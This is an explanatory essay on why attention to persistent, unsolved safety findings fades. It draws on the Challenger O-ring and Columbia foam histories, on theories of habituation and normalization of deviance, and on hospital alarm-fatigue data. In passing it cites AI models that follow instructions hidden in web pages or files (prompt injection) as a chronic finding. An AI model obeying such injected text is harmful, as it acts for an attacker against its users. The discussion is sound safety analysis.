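# Why organizations tire of persistent unsolved safety findings, and how that is countered

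## What a persistent safety finding is and why attention to it fades

Organizations that run hazardous technology keep lists of the problems they find, and they resolve many of them quickly. When NASA found a cracked fuel duct on a Space Shuttle main engine, it stopped flying until engineers had permanently repaired the duct. But when insulating foam broke off during launch, engineers recorded it on flight after flight and the Shuttle kept flying. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the difference to how the two faults looked at the time. The crack was a clear threat to the vehicle, while foam loss was ambiguous and the Shuttle seemed to tolerate it.

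A chronic finding is a safety problem that people know about, have measured repeatedly and cannot yet fix completely. Foam loss was one example. Others are a hospital alarm that is usually false and an AI model that still follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The definition excludes hazards that nobody has noticed and faults with a known repair that somebody has put off, although in practice it can be hard to tell whether a problem has no fix or just no fix at a price anyone will pay.

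Procedures for tracking faults usually aim at closure, which means formally marking a finding as needing no further work. This suits a cracked duct, but a chronic finding always needs more work, and people drift into treating it either as fixed or as no longer worth attention, with no status in between. Well-meant measures can reinforce this solved-or-ignored framing. *Advancing Safety in the Oil and Gas Industry* (Canada Energy Regulator, 2021), written by three Canadian regulators, lists a long gap between the report of a safety concern and its resolution among the signs of a weak organization. That is a fair test for a leaking valve, but a chronic finding stays unresolved, so a manager whose bonus depends on the gap can shorten it only by marking the finding closed.

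In the meantime, an organization can put in a compensating control, a measure that limits the harm from a flaw while the flaw remains. For example, a county that cannot afford to rebuild a weak bridge can post a weight limit. The term is stricter in computer security, where NIST, the US standards institute, limits *compensating controls* to substitutes that give "equivalent or comparable protection" to the standard measure. Many of the measures people take against chronic findings would not qualify. A weight limit works only while someone checks the trucks, so a compensating control depends on the same attention that tends to fade.

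### Five reasons why the response fades

The simplest reason is habituation, in which a response to a signal weakens because the signal repeats. A person who moves in beside a railway line wakes at every night train in the first week but sleeps through them two months later, even though the trains are just as loud.

Biologists define habituation narrowly. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, uses Rankin and colleagues' 2009 definition, "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", which excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. *Learning in Plants* lists several regularities. The response falls steeply at first and then levels off, weak and rapidly repeated signals lose their effect soonest, and the loss spreads to similar signals. The response returns after a long pause or a strong new stimulus, but the strong stimulus also loses its effect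 when repeated. A mild warning that pops up forty times a day therefore meets the conditions for rapid habituation, and it may dull the response to similar warnings. These findings describe single organisms, and it is doubtful that a review board that meets four times a year habituates in the same sense, though its members may.

People can also stop responding to a warning because they have reasonably judged that it is usually false. Nobody goes to the window when a car alarm goes off in the street, because cats and passing trucks set off the last fifty. Responding more slowly or less often because earlier warnings were false is called the cry-wolf effect.

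An experiment on Western Australian magpies helps to separate this discounting from habituation. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, researchers played the birds eight alarm calls in a row, with a snake present or absent. Without a snake, the share of time the birds spent vigilant fell from 59 percent after the first call to 9 percent after the eighth. With a snake, it fell from 72 to 56 percent, which the researchers treated as no difference. Both groups heard the same number of calls, so repetition alone does not explain why the birds relaxed. This evidence is not conclusive, because a bird that can see a snake has reason to stay alert whatever it hears.

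Designers accept many false alarms on purpose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces them to a fail-safe approach. To miss as few dangerous events as possible, engineers set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers the alarm. When the danger is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a fault is present on one check in 1,000, and a detector always catches it but also goes off on 5 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. About 50 of every 51 alarms are then false. People who hear many alarms that need no action, as happens on hospital wards, respond to them less. This alarm fatigue is probably a mix of discounting and habituation.

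The strength of the cry-wolf effect remains uncertain, at least for drivers. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warning sounds. The article cites earlier simulator studies in which drivers complied less when false alarms were common, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference.

In other cases people notice the signal and believe it, but no longer think it matters. A driver whose brake warning light comes on drives carefully for a week. After a year of safe trips, the driver tells a nervous passenger that the light always does that. Vaughan calls the organizational version normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually redefines a departure from a standard as acceptable. She applies the term to O-ring erosion and foam loss on the Shuttle.

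A series of good outcomes drives the redefinition. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, call the step from "no disaster so far" to "safe" logically invalid. That is a little too strong, because a safe run is some evidence of safety, though it is weak. A machine that fails on one run in 25 has a 38 percent chance of getting through 24 runs without a failure. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) has a related worry about prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly obeys text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about it without attacks that cause real economic harm and make headlines.

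People who believe that speaking up is futile still notice hazards but are less likely to report them. For example, a tenant reports a dead light in the stairwell three times and gets a polite reply each time, but nobody fixes it. When the light on the next floor fails, the tenant buys a flashlight instead of reporting it.

People may stop reporting because it seems futile or because they fear blame, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. Carayon (2007), in *Production Pressures*, recounts a case study of a car plant where workers were allowed to stop the assembly line, but anyone who did so became known as the weak link. A promise of no blame might help there, but it would not help the tenant, whom nobody threatened. The Canadian regulators say staff should be able to report without fear of blame and should trust that someone will act on what they report. That trust is hard to earn when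 a finding is chronic, because the organization cannot supply the repair that would reward the reporter. The regulators also warn that a fall in reports does not mean that the culture is strong.

Finally, other work can displace a finding even when nobody has changed their mind about it. A household means to treat a damp wall, but the boiler breaks, and then the car. When the house goes up for sale, somebody paints over the stain and crosses the wall off the list without treating it. Vaughan says that relapse after an accident is usually explained in a similar way, with a burst of attention fading as the routine and stress of daily work draw effort elsewhere and old habits return. She adds that nobody can know how far this was true of NASA.

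These reasons look alike from outside, but a remedy for one can be useless against another. If people have habituated to a warning, changing its look or showing it less often may restore their response. If staff discount an alarm because it is often false, a new sound won't make it more accurate, and they need a better alarm or a quick way to check it. Where people have redefined a hazard as normal, someone who did not help to relax the original standard should compare the present state with it. People who have given up reporting need to hear what happened after their reports, even if the flaw is still there. When other work has displaced a finding, it needs an owner with protected time, which training can't provide. Organizations will usually show a mixture of these reasons. The quickest way to tell them apart is probably to ask the people involved whether they noticed the signal, believed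 it, thought it dangerous, expected anyone to act, and had the time.

### Turner's incubation period and Downs's attention cycle

The idea that disasters develop over a long period owes much to the sociologist Barry Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. Turner worked from public inquiry reports, and *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on the work, describes the sequence he found in them. An organization begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A precipitating event then exposes these events, and disaster follows. Rescuers improvise, and afterwards people revise their beliefs, often with the help of an inquiry's recommendations.

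Turner gave several reasons why nobody notices the problems in time. Beliefs are rigid, and people dismiss complaints from outsiders. A "decoy" problem absorbs attention and hides a bigger one. Rules are out of date, so breaches pass without comment. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes the result as a failure of information in which people filter out warning signals or do not recognize them, and the problems build up. *Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) connects Turner's model with Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*.

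A chronic finding fits this theory awkwardly. Turner limited the incubating chain to events that people miss or misperceive. If an incident's only cause was a poor response to a recognized warning, he was inclined to class it as an accident, not a disaster. But people do perceive a chronic finding, and may have measured it for years. It fits the theory only as a misperceived event, because everyone sees the damage but misjudges what it means. In *The Failure of Hindsight*, Toft (1992) comes closer to the problem by complaining that people often knew the cause of a disaster beforehand and did little or nothing about it.

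The economist Anthony Downs proposed an explanation for why attention falls even when everybody knows about the problem. His 1972 essay on the "issue-attention cycle", which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length, describes five stages in the American public's attention. At first, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also euphorically confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people gradually learn what a solution would require, including giving up arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and some get bored, while a newer issue begins to alarm the public. In the last stage, the old issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

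The early confidence in Downs's cycle is the important step for chronic findings. People who expect a quick and complete solution see no value in partial progress, so they are simply disappointed when the cost becomes clear. Treating a finding as either solved or ignored leaves no room for partial progress either. Downs also observed that institutions governments create at the peak of attention almost always outlive it, and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one not yet discovered. That is a reason to set up standing arrangements while people are still alarmed.

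Downs argued from examples, without measuring attention, and limited the argument to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and have no intrinsic excitement. Thingfinder adds that in Gallup's polls economic conditions are a perennial concern while other issues come and go, as one would expect if attention lasts where most people feel the harm themselves. A safety finding inside a company can easily meet all three of Downs's conditions, because the danger falls on a few passengers or patients, many people benefit from the schedule, and most days pass without an incident.

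### Safety culture, production pressure and structural secrecy

Whether a finding holds attention also depends on the organization's safety culture and production pressure. Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that shape how an organization treats hazards and the people who report them. Production pressure is the influence of schedules, costs and competition on safety decisions. Carayon illustrates it with an anesthesiologist who was already supervising three operations and reluctantly agreed to cover for a sick colleague. Rushed, the doctor took the wrong muscle relaxant from the refrigerator, but the patient recovered. In a 1994 survey of Californian anesthesiologists that Carayon cites, 49 percent had seen a colleague under pressure to give anesthesia in a way they considered unsafe.

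Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, is the loss of safety information through division of labor and reporting lines, without anyone hiding it. Each level of a hierarchy relies on the assessment it gets from the level below. An engineer's "we do not know why this happens, but the damage has stayed small" can reach the top as "within limits", and the people there cannot check it independently. Even when everyone knows that the problem exists, those responsible for oversight may not know how serious it is.

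Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, where safety teams, product teams and leadership have different incentives and different information. They point to safety researchers who left and publicly accused the companies of putting products first. They concede that these departures are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions, so their case about AI companies rests for now mostly on analogy.

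### The problem of selecting cases by their disasters

Much of this theory comes from organizations in which something went badly wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes, objected that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and omit those with the same characteristics that did not. This error is called selecting on the dependent variable, and Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) explains it with lottery tickets. Most winners might have played their birthdays, but that is no reason to play yours if 20 million people did so and lost for every one who won. Similarly, a researcher who looked only at crashes might conclude that sobriety is dangerous, because 68 percent of deaths in US traffic crashes involve sober drivers.

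The Canadian statement, for example, cites a review by Fleming and Scott of 17 major petrochemical accidents between 1980 and 2010. According to the review, poor safety culture contributed to 14 of them and normalization of deviance appeared in nine. To tell whether the nine suggest that normalization of deviance causes accidents, we would need the same count for plants that had no major accident in those years. If about half of those plants had also normalized some deviance, the figure would be no evidence of a causal link.

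Organizations with chronic safety findings would most like to copy places that lived with a known flaw for decades and kept it in check. Those cases are missing from the evidence because such places attract no inquiry and publish little. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical disasters partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

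Some records accumulate even without a disaster. Hospitals count alarms, airlines log the defects they fly with, and AI developers publish successive versions of their safety policies. Barkett and colleagues propose using those policies to test whether the companies are learning, in which case revisions should follow new safety information, or normalizing deviance, in which case revisions should follow competitive events.

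## O-ring erosion and foam loss on the Space Shuttle

People study the Space Shuttle because it had two disasters, so it has the weakness of any case chosen for its outcome. But it is well documented. Two inquiries published the test results, memos and meeting charts for two chronic findings, so a reader can follow both from flight to flight and see what people knew when they decided to launch again. The first was damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets. One of those seals failed on January 28, 1986, destroying *Challenger* and killing its crew of seven. The second was foam breaking off the fuel tank, which led to the loss of *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003.

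### What the booster seals did

The Shuttle took off with a solid-fuel booster on each side of its fuel tank. Morton Thiokol built each booster's motor in steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. The rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in, with a layer of heat-resistant putty between them and the gas. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was a backup. O-rings also sealed the joint at the nozzle.

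Sometimes gas got through a hole in the putty and burned away some of the rubber, which engineers called erosion. If the ring had already sealed, the gas cut a notch in it but the joint held. Otherwise, gas blew past the ring and removed the rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described this "blow-by" as a race between sealing and eroding. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original allowance for erosion was zero.

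### How the allowance grew

The first warning came in 1977, before any Shuttle had flown, when engineers tested a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. They had calculated that the pressure would close the joint, but it bent the joint open by up to 0.052 inches, which reduced the squeeze on the O-rings. Thiokol doubted that this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos for the branch chief to sign, one in 1978 that warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and another in 1979. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo.

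In 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. Engineers acknowledged in the rating that they did not know whether the secondary ring would seal once the joint had opened. After more tests, Marshall dropped the R in December 1982, which made the primary ring a single point of failure. Program rules required a backup, so NASA headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. The stricter rating changed little. Managers testified that they still counted on the secondary ring in all but the worst cases, and some documents at Marshall and Thiokol carried the old rating long afterwards.

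By then the damage had begun.

| Flight | What engineers found | Standard they applied | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring between segments | The design allowed none | Fly; nobody raised it at the next top-level readiness review or gave it a tracking number |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a segment joint and a nozzle joint | A calculated maximum of 0.090 inches; a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory | Fly, accepting that some erosion was possible |
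| 51-C, January 1985, joints at 53°F | Blow-by in two segment joints; first heat damage to a secondary ring | Consistency with earlier damage, and the presence of a backup | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on a nozzle ring that never sealed; 0.032 inches on its backup | The calculated maximum, now exceeded | Impose a launch constraint, then waive it for each flight |

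The accepted amount of erosion rose from none to a calculated maximum, and then to whatever had occurred before. The calculated maximum of 0.090 inches was only about 5 percent below the tested 0.095. When the ring on 51-B lost almost twice the maximum, engineers said that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and that this one had not because a weak leak test had let a faulty ring through. They raised the test pressure. At the hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, objected that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the segment joints was suspect too.

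The leak test itself contributed to the O-ring damage. Technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed. Higher pressure was better at exposing a bad ring, but it also blew holes in the putty. Nozzle-ring damage appeared on 12 percent of flights at the original pressure, 56 percent after the first increase and 88 percent after the second. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection and kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof that the rings could seal. That choice was defensible, but it also gave everyone a familiar explanation for the rise in damage, which probably made it less alarming.

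Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes a five-step cycle that repeats through this history: a signal of danger, official acknowledgment, a review of the evidence, official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. After 41-B, for example, the eroded rings were the signal, and Thiokol acknowledged it by filing a problem report. In their review, engineers compared the damage with the 0.090-inch maximum. Headquarters accepted the risk on March 30, 1984, and the next Shuttle flew a week later.

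Each review then started from the previous acceptance. In February 1985, when headquarters considered the cold-weather damage from 51-C, the briefing chart cited the March 1984 review as one reason to accept the damage. The chart was Marshall's one-page summary of an 18-page analysis, and it omitted the analysis's remark that low temperature made blow-by more likely.

Competent engineers would go through the same five steps with a harmless fault, so the cycle alone does not show that anything is wrong. The danger was in treating an earlier acceptance as evidence of safety. The only numerical limit was also set aside as soon as a measurement exceeded it.

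### Waiving the constraint and closing the problem

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed the launch constraint in July 1985. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant checking at each readiness review whether recent damage was still within past experience. That interpretation made waivers routine, but it is hard to reconcile with the written rule because nozzle rings eroded again on four of those six flights.

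NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management. The Presidential Commission found that Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two most senior managers in the launch decision, knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Thiokol's witnesses said they hadn't known about the constraint either, although the company's own letters cited the record that contained it.

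Brian Russell of Thiokol testified that in a monthly telephone review in December 1985, Marshall asked contractors to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell understood that the request came from Marshall's director of engineering. He drew up 17 reasons for closing the O-ring erosion problem, some of which were tests that Thiokol had not yet run. His superior forwarded the request to close the problem to NASA on December 10 and noted that a full solution was still some time away.

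Russell explained that a problem normally left the list after somebody had corrected it and verified the correction. Rogers asked why he had wanted to close a problem that his own task force was still trying to solve. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell replied. Another commissioner concluded that somebody did not want to be bothered with reviewing the seals before every flight. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem closed.

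Mulloy testified that he had rejected Thiokol's request and that the tracking system's staff had entered the closure by mistake. He also blamed that mistake for the constraint's absence from the *Challenger* readiness review. The dates fit that explanation poorly. Headquarters held its review on January 15, eight days before the entry, although Marshall had logged the request in December. The Commission also found no mention of the constraint in the readiness briefings for any earlier flight. The closure therefore probably did not cause the accident.

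It is still the best documented instance of pressure to clear a list. The request was about the age of the entries, and a chronic finding is always among the oldest, so the seals could come under it without anyone believing they were safe. The director of engineering whom Russell named had written in September that the seals needed priority attention, so if Russell's recollection is right, the same person wanted both the flaw repaired and the entry removed.

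On the evening of January 27, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. In discussing temperature, participants compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. Perrow criticized the same selection error in accident studies. Across all 24 flights, including the undamaged ones, segment joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F at launch. Nozzle O-rings had also eroded in warm weather, which may have hidden the pattern.

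### Foam loss before *Columbia*

Foam loss had a similar history but caused much less argument, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The fuel tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and foam insulation kept ice from building up on it. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris because the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, had a heat shield so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. On the first flight in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Most later flights also lost foam. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and repairing them became routine work between flights.

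A NASA rule might have stopped this. If staff recorded an event as an "in-flight anomaly", then before the next launch somebody had to resolve it or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. If nobody could fix a problem, staff needed a new reason to close it each time. Some of the biggest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the orbiter joined the tank. After the first known loss there, in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, though nobody had dealt with the foam. In 1990 engineers suspected that trapped gas was the cause and poked vent holes in nearby foam. After a third loss in 1992, one office closed its anomaly as an "accepted risk" and another closed its own as not a safety issue.

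Those two labels meant different things, but the Board found that managers came to use them almost interchangeably. NASA defined an accepted risk as a real threat that people fully understood and thought unlikely to recur. Foam loss did not qualify, because it kept recurring and nobody understood it well. Managers also called foam loss "in-family", a term for problems that NASA had already met and analyzed.

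In one case, NASA kept a foam anomaly open while engineers worked on it. After heavy tile damage in 1997, they tried thinner foam and vent holes over nine flights. NASA then closed the anomaly because the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the Board was just the level before the damage got worse.

The clearest warning came in 1988, when material from a booster's nose cap, rather than foam, struck *Atlantis*, made 707 dents and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie behind the missing tile, and the mission's commander thought re-entry heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA closed the issue before the next mission because it was changing the nose-cap material.

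In October 2002 a piece of the bipod ramp hit a booster and gouged its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an anomaly, as the agency had done after every earlier bipod loss it knew of. Managers instead assigned an "action", which required the tank's engineers to find the cause but let flights continue in the meantime. The original deadline fell after the next launch, and managers later postponed it until after the following launch, *Columbia*'s.

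Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, later argued that people defend an organization's established practices by trivializing uncomfortable evidence or sending it to studies and reviews until the central issue is obscured. Defense.info's *Weak Signals, Hard Decisions* (2026), which recounts his argument, adds that people can do this without malice. An open-ended study during which flights continue closely fits Gehman's description.

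The case for flying the next mission was weak even on the information available then. In a slide presentation, the tank project's manager wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed and said that its foam was as likely to come off as before. Headquarters safety staff estimated a 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on, but they had started their count too late to include three known losses. The Board reviewed the 72 flights with usable pictures and found seven losses, two of which NASA had missed, so the true risk was about ten times the 1 percent implied by the staff's estimate.

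A delay would have disrupted the Space Station schedule. The Station's crew was due to come home, and NASA had promised to launch a major Station module by February 19, 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date.

*Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003. The documents for its readiness review did not mention the unresolved foam loss, because it had been classified as an action and the rules required discussion only of anomalies. Foam struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Managers declined to have the wing photographed in orbit, and *Columbia* broke up during reentry.

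### Why the reforms after *Challenger* did not last

After 1986, NASA moved control of the Shuttle program to headquarters, built systems to record anomalies and track trends, let engineers attend every level of readiness review, and brought astronauts into management. It also set up a headquarters safety office to make up for the earlier absence of safety staff. No witness had mentioned them in many hours of testimony to the Presidential Commission, and nobody had invited them to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

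The new office never got the power the Commission had recommended. Vaughan explains that each NASA center kept its own safety organization, funded by the activities it was supposed to check. Because of budget cuts, NASA then reduced its safety staff and gave more of their work to contractors, and trend analysis deteriorated. The Station revived schedule pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003, safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

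After *Challenger*, NASA introduced the label "in-family" so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but familiar ones got less as a result. The Board also argued that the number of reforms encouraged a belief that the system was now safe. Eighty-seven missions without a major accident must have strengthened that belief.

Vaughan traces the failure to the first diagnosis, in which the Commission criticized managers' decisions and poor communication. NASA moved the managers responsible or let them retire early, but the budgets and political promises that had shaped their decisions stayed in place. Even after *Columbia*, two NASA administrators asked Vaughan why replacing certain individuals was not the answer. A similar pattern had returned after 17 years and a change of personnel, which is fairly good evidence that replacing people was not the answer. But NASA could not have carried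 out Vaughan's alternative alone, since Congress and the White House set its budget.

### Did managers knowingly gamble?

A simpler explanation is that managers knew the danger and took the chance. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Most of the dispute is about whether they knew or only should have known.

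Vaughan at first agreed with Feynman. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission's report had made her expect "amoral, calculating managers". To test this, she looked for broken rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that these were essential to misconduct as she defined it. In the archives, she instead found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure, and that engineers thought their repairs were working because the Shuttle kept coming back.

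The engineers' behavior supports her. Boisjoly, the best-known dissenter, testified that data on how the rings sealed in the first moments after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall also gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and concluded that it was safe to fly. They probably would not have shared that history if they had been knowingly taking a gamble and hiding the risk.

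Still, some people did see a gamble and put it in writing. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if the 51-B failure recurred in a segment joint, the joint might or might not hold, and the crew could die. He called it a mistake to have flown "without fear of failure" while the company looked for a solution. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motors' ignition system and final assembly, told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but later admitted that he had not told the right people. Boisjoly wrote his warning six months before the accident, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's claim that the comparison with roulette is possible only in hindsight goes too far for the O-rings. These documents do not show what Mulloy privately believed, but whatever he believed, he broke a rule by not reporting the constraint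 to his superiors.

The charge of hindsight is harder to dismiss for foam than for the O-rings. The Board found no series of worried memos like the one before *Challenger*. A 1990 risk analysis by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, which the Board describes, put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission. It attributed 40 percent of that risk to debris, or about 1 in 2,500 per mission, which a reasonable manager might have ranked below other dangers. But the estimate covered tiles, and the foam that fatally damaged *Columbia* hit the panels on the front edge of the wing. Nobody at NASA had tested what a piece of the bipod ramp would do to those panels. That omission can be criticized without hindsight, because foam had been coming off for 20 years.

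Vaughan's explanation also has less independent support than the agreement between two inquiries suggests, because she worked on the Board's staff and wrote the chapter that compares the accidents. That chapter says that NASA downgraded the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R, but the Commission's report says that the rating went from 1R to 1. NASA made the rating stricter and people carried on as before, but the chapter's mistake makes it look as if NASA steadily relaxed its official ratings.

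### Evidence from other industries and the laboratory

Other researchers have applied the theory widely, and Barkett and colleagues have extended it to AI developers. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for work on high-risk industries and found 33 suitable studies for *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They identified four themes: people get used to a risk, production pressure pushes them to continue, the workplace culture permits it, and nothing bad happens for a while. All four are evident in the Shuttle's history.

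The review is weak evidence of cause because Sedlar and colleagues coded the text of studies that already used the concept. It shows which factors researchers mention, and many of those researchers had read Vaughan. Like the petrochemical review, it lacks a comparison with organizations that had no accident. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and want it tested against primary data. The University of Aberdeen, where the work was done, still says there is a lack of comprehensive research on why and how such normalization develops in the energy industry.

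An experiment can control how often people encounter a problem. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked them to pick out the blue ones. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. People also broadened their idea of a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when those became rare. With the dots, this happened even when the experimenters warned people about it and paid them to resist. Scientific American notes that people's concept of "blue" narrowed when blue dots became more common.

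The Shuttle case resembles the contraction, because a given amount of damage may stop looking like a problem if damage turns up on most flights. The expansion could affect any list of findings, because reviewers who have dealt with the serious problems may start adding milder ones. The list then never gets shorter, and the people working through it may conclude that their efforts achieve nothing.

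Neither effect transfers easily to the Shuttle. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on visual search finds the opposite of the 2018 result. When targets are rare, people miss more of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Which way judgment shifts seems to depend on the task. The dot experiment also had no written definition of blue, whereas the Shuttle's engineers measured erosion in thousandths of an inch and had a rule that there should be none. A shift in perception can't change a number like that, so somebody had to propose a new limit and somebody else had to approve it. For the O-rings, their names are on the documents.

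## Hospital monitor alarms

Hospital monitors sound so often that researchers can count the alarms, film the staff and time each response. This provides far more evidence on how people react to a repeated warning than NASA's booster seals did, with only 24 flights before *Challenger*. But most monitor alarms are false or need no action, so they are a different kind of signal from a chronic finding.

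A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a preset limit or when its software detects an abnormal rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recounts a death that made the news in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

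### 2.5 million alarms in a month

Drew's team recorded every patient monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear 187 alarms from them in a 12-hour shift.

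The study's best-known figure is that 88.8 percent of arrhythmia alarms (those for abnormal heart rhythms) were false. That figure comes from the 12,671 alarms that four nurse scientists checked, about 1 percent of the 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms that month. The checked alarms were of six types that the hospital had set to sound. In *Hospital Logs Staggering 2.5 Million Alarms in Just a Month*, UCSF's press office applied the percentage to all 1,154,201 alarms. Nobody had checked the rest, and most of them were silent notices of premature heartbeats.

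One patient accounted for 45 percent of the alarms in the sample. The electrical signal from that patient's heart was weak in some of the monitor's leads, so the software kept missing beats. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too. The share of alarms that were false ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal without treatment, to 97 percent for a slow ventricular rhythm.

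Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can be deadly but often stops by itself within seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, but staff could nearly always have ignored this alarm without consequence.

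A large part of the false-alarm problem could be fixed, although no adjustment would have removed all of it. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm set off 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's heart rate hovered just above a limit of 130 that nobody had changed. In 91 percent of the false alarms for a stopped heart, the researchers could see a heartbeat in at least one of the monitor's leads.

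### Why a sensitive alarm is usually wrong

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real events that set it off, and its specificity is the share of normal readings that don't. Suppose the event is present in 1 percent of readings, sensitivity is 99 percent and specificity is 90 percent. In 10,000 readings there are 100 events, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also goes off on 10 percent of the 9,900 normal readings, or 990. Of the 1,089 alarms, 99 are true, or about 9 percent.

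In general, if *p* is the share of readings with a real event, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity:

share of alarms that are true = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Raising specificity to 99 percent cuts the false alarms from 990 to 99, so half of all alarms are then true. Raising sensitivity to 100 percent instead would add only one true alarm. If the event becomes ten times rarer, only 9 percent of the improved detector's alarms are true, the same share as before the improvement, so the same monitor gives a higher proportion of false alarms on healthier patients. The arithmetic applies to any screen for rare events, including prompts that ask a person to approve an AI agent's actions.

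Ignoring some alarms can therefore be reasonable. If 9 percent of alarms are useful, a nurse who answers every one makes about ten needless trips for each useful one, and each trip takes time from another patient. If each response took one minute, the 187 alarms in the shift described above would take more than three hours. A nurse who knows that a child's oxygen sensor slips whenever the child kicks has good reason to finish giving another patient's medicine before answering that alarm.

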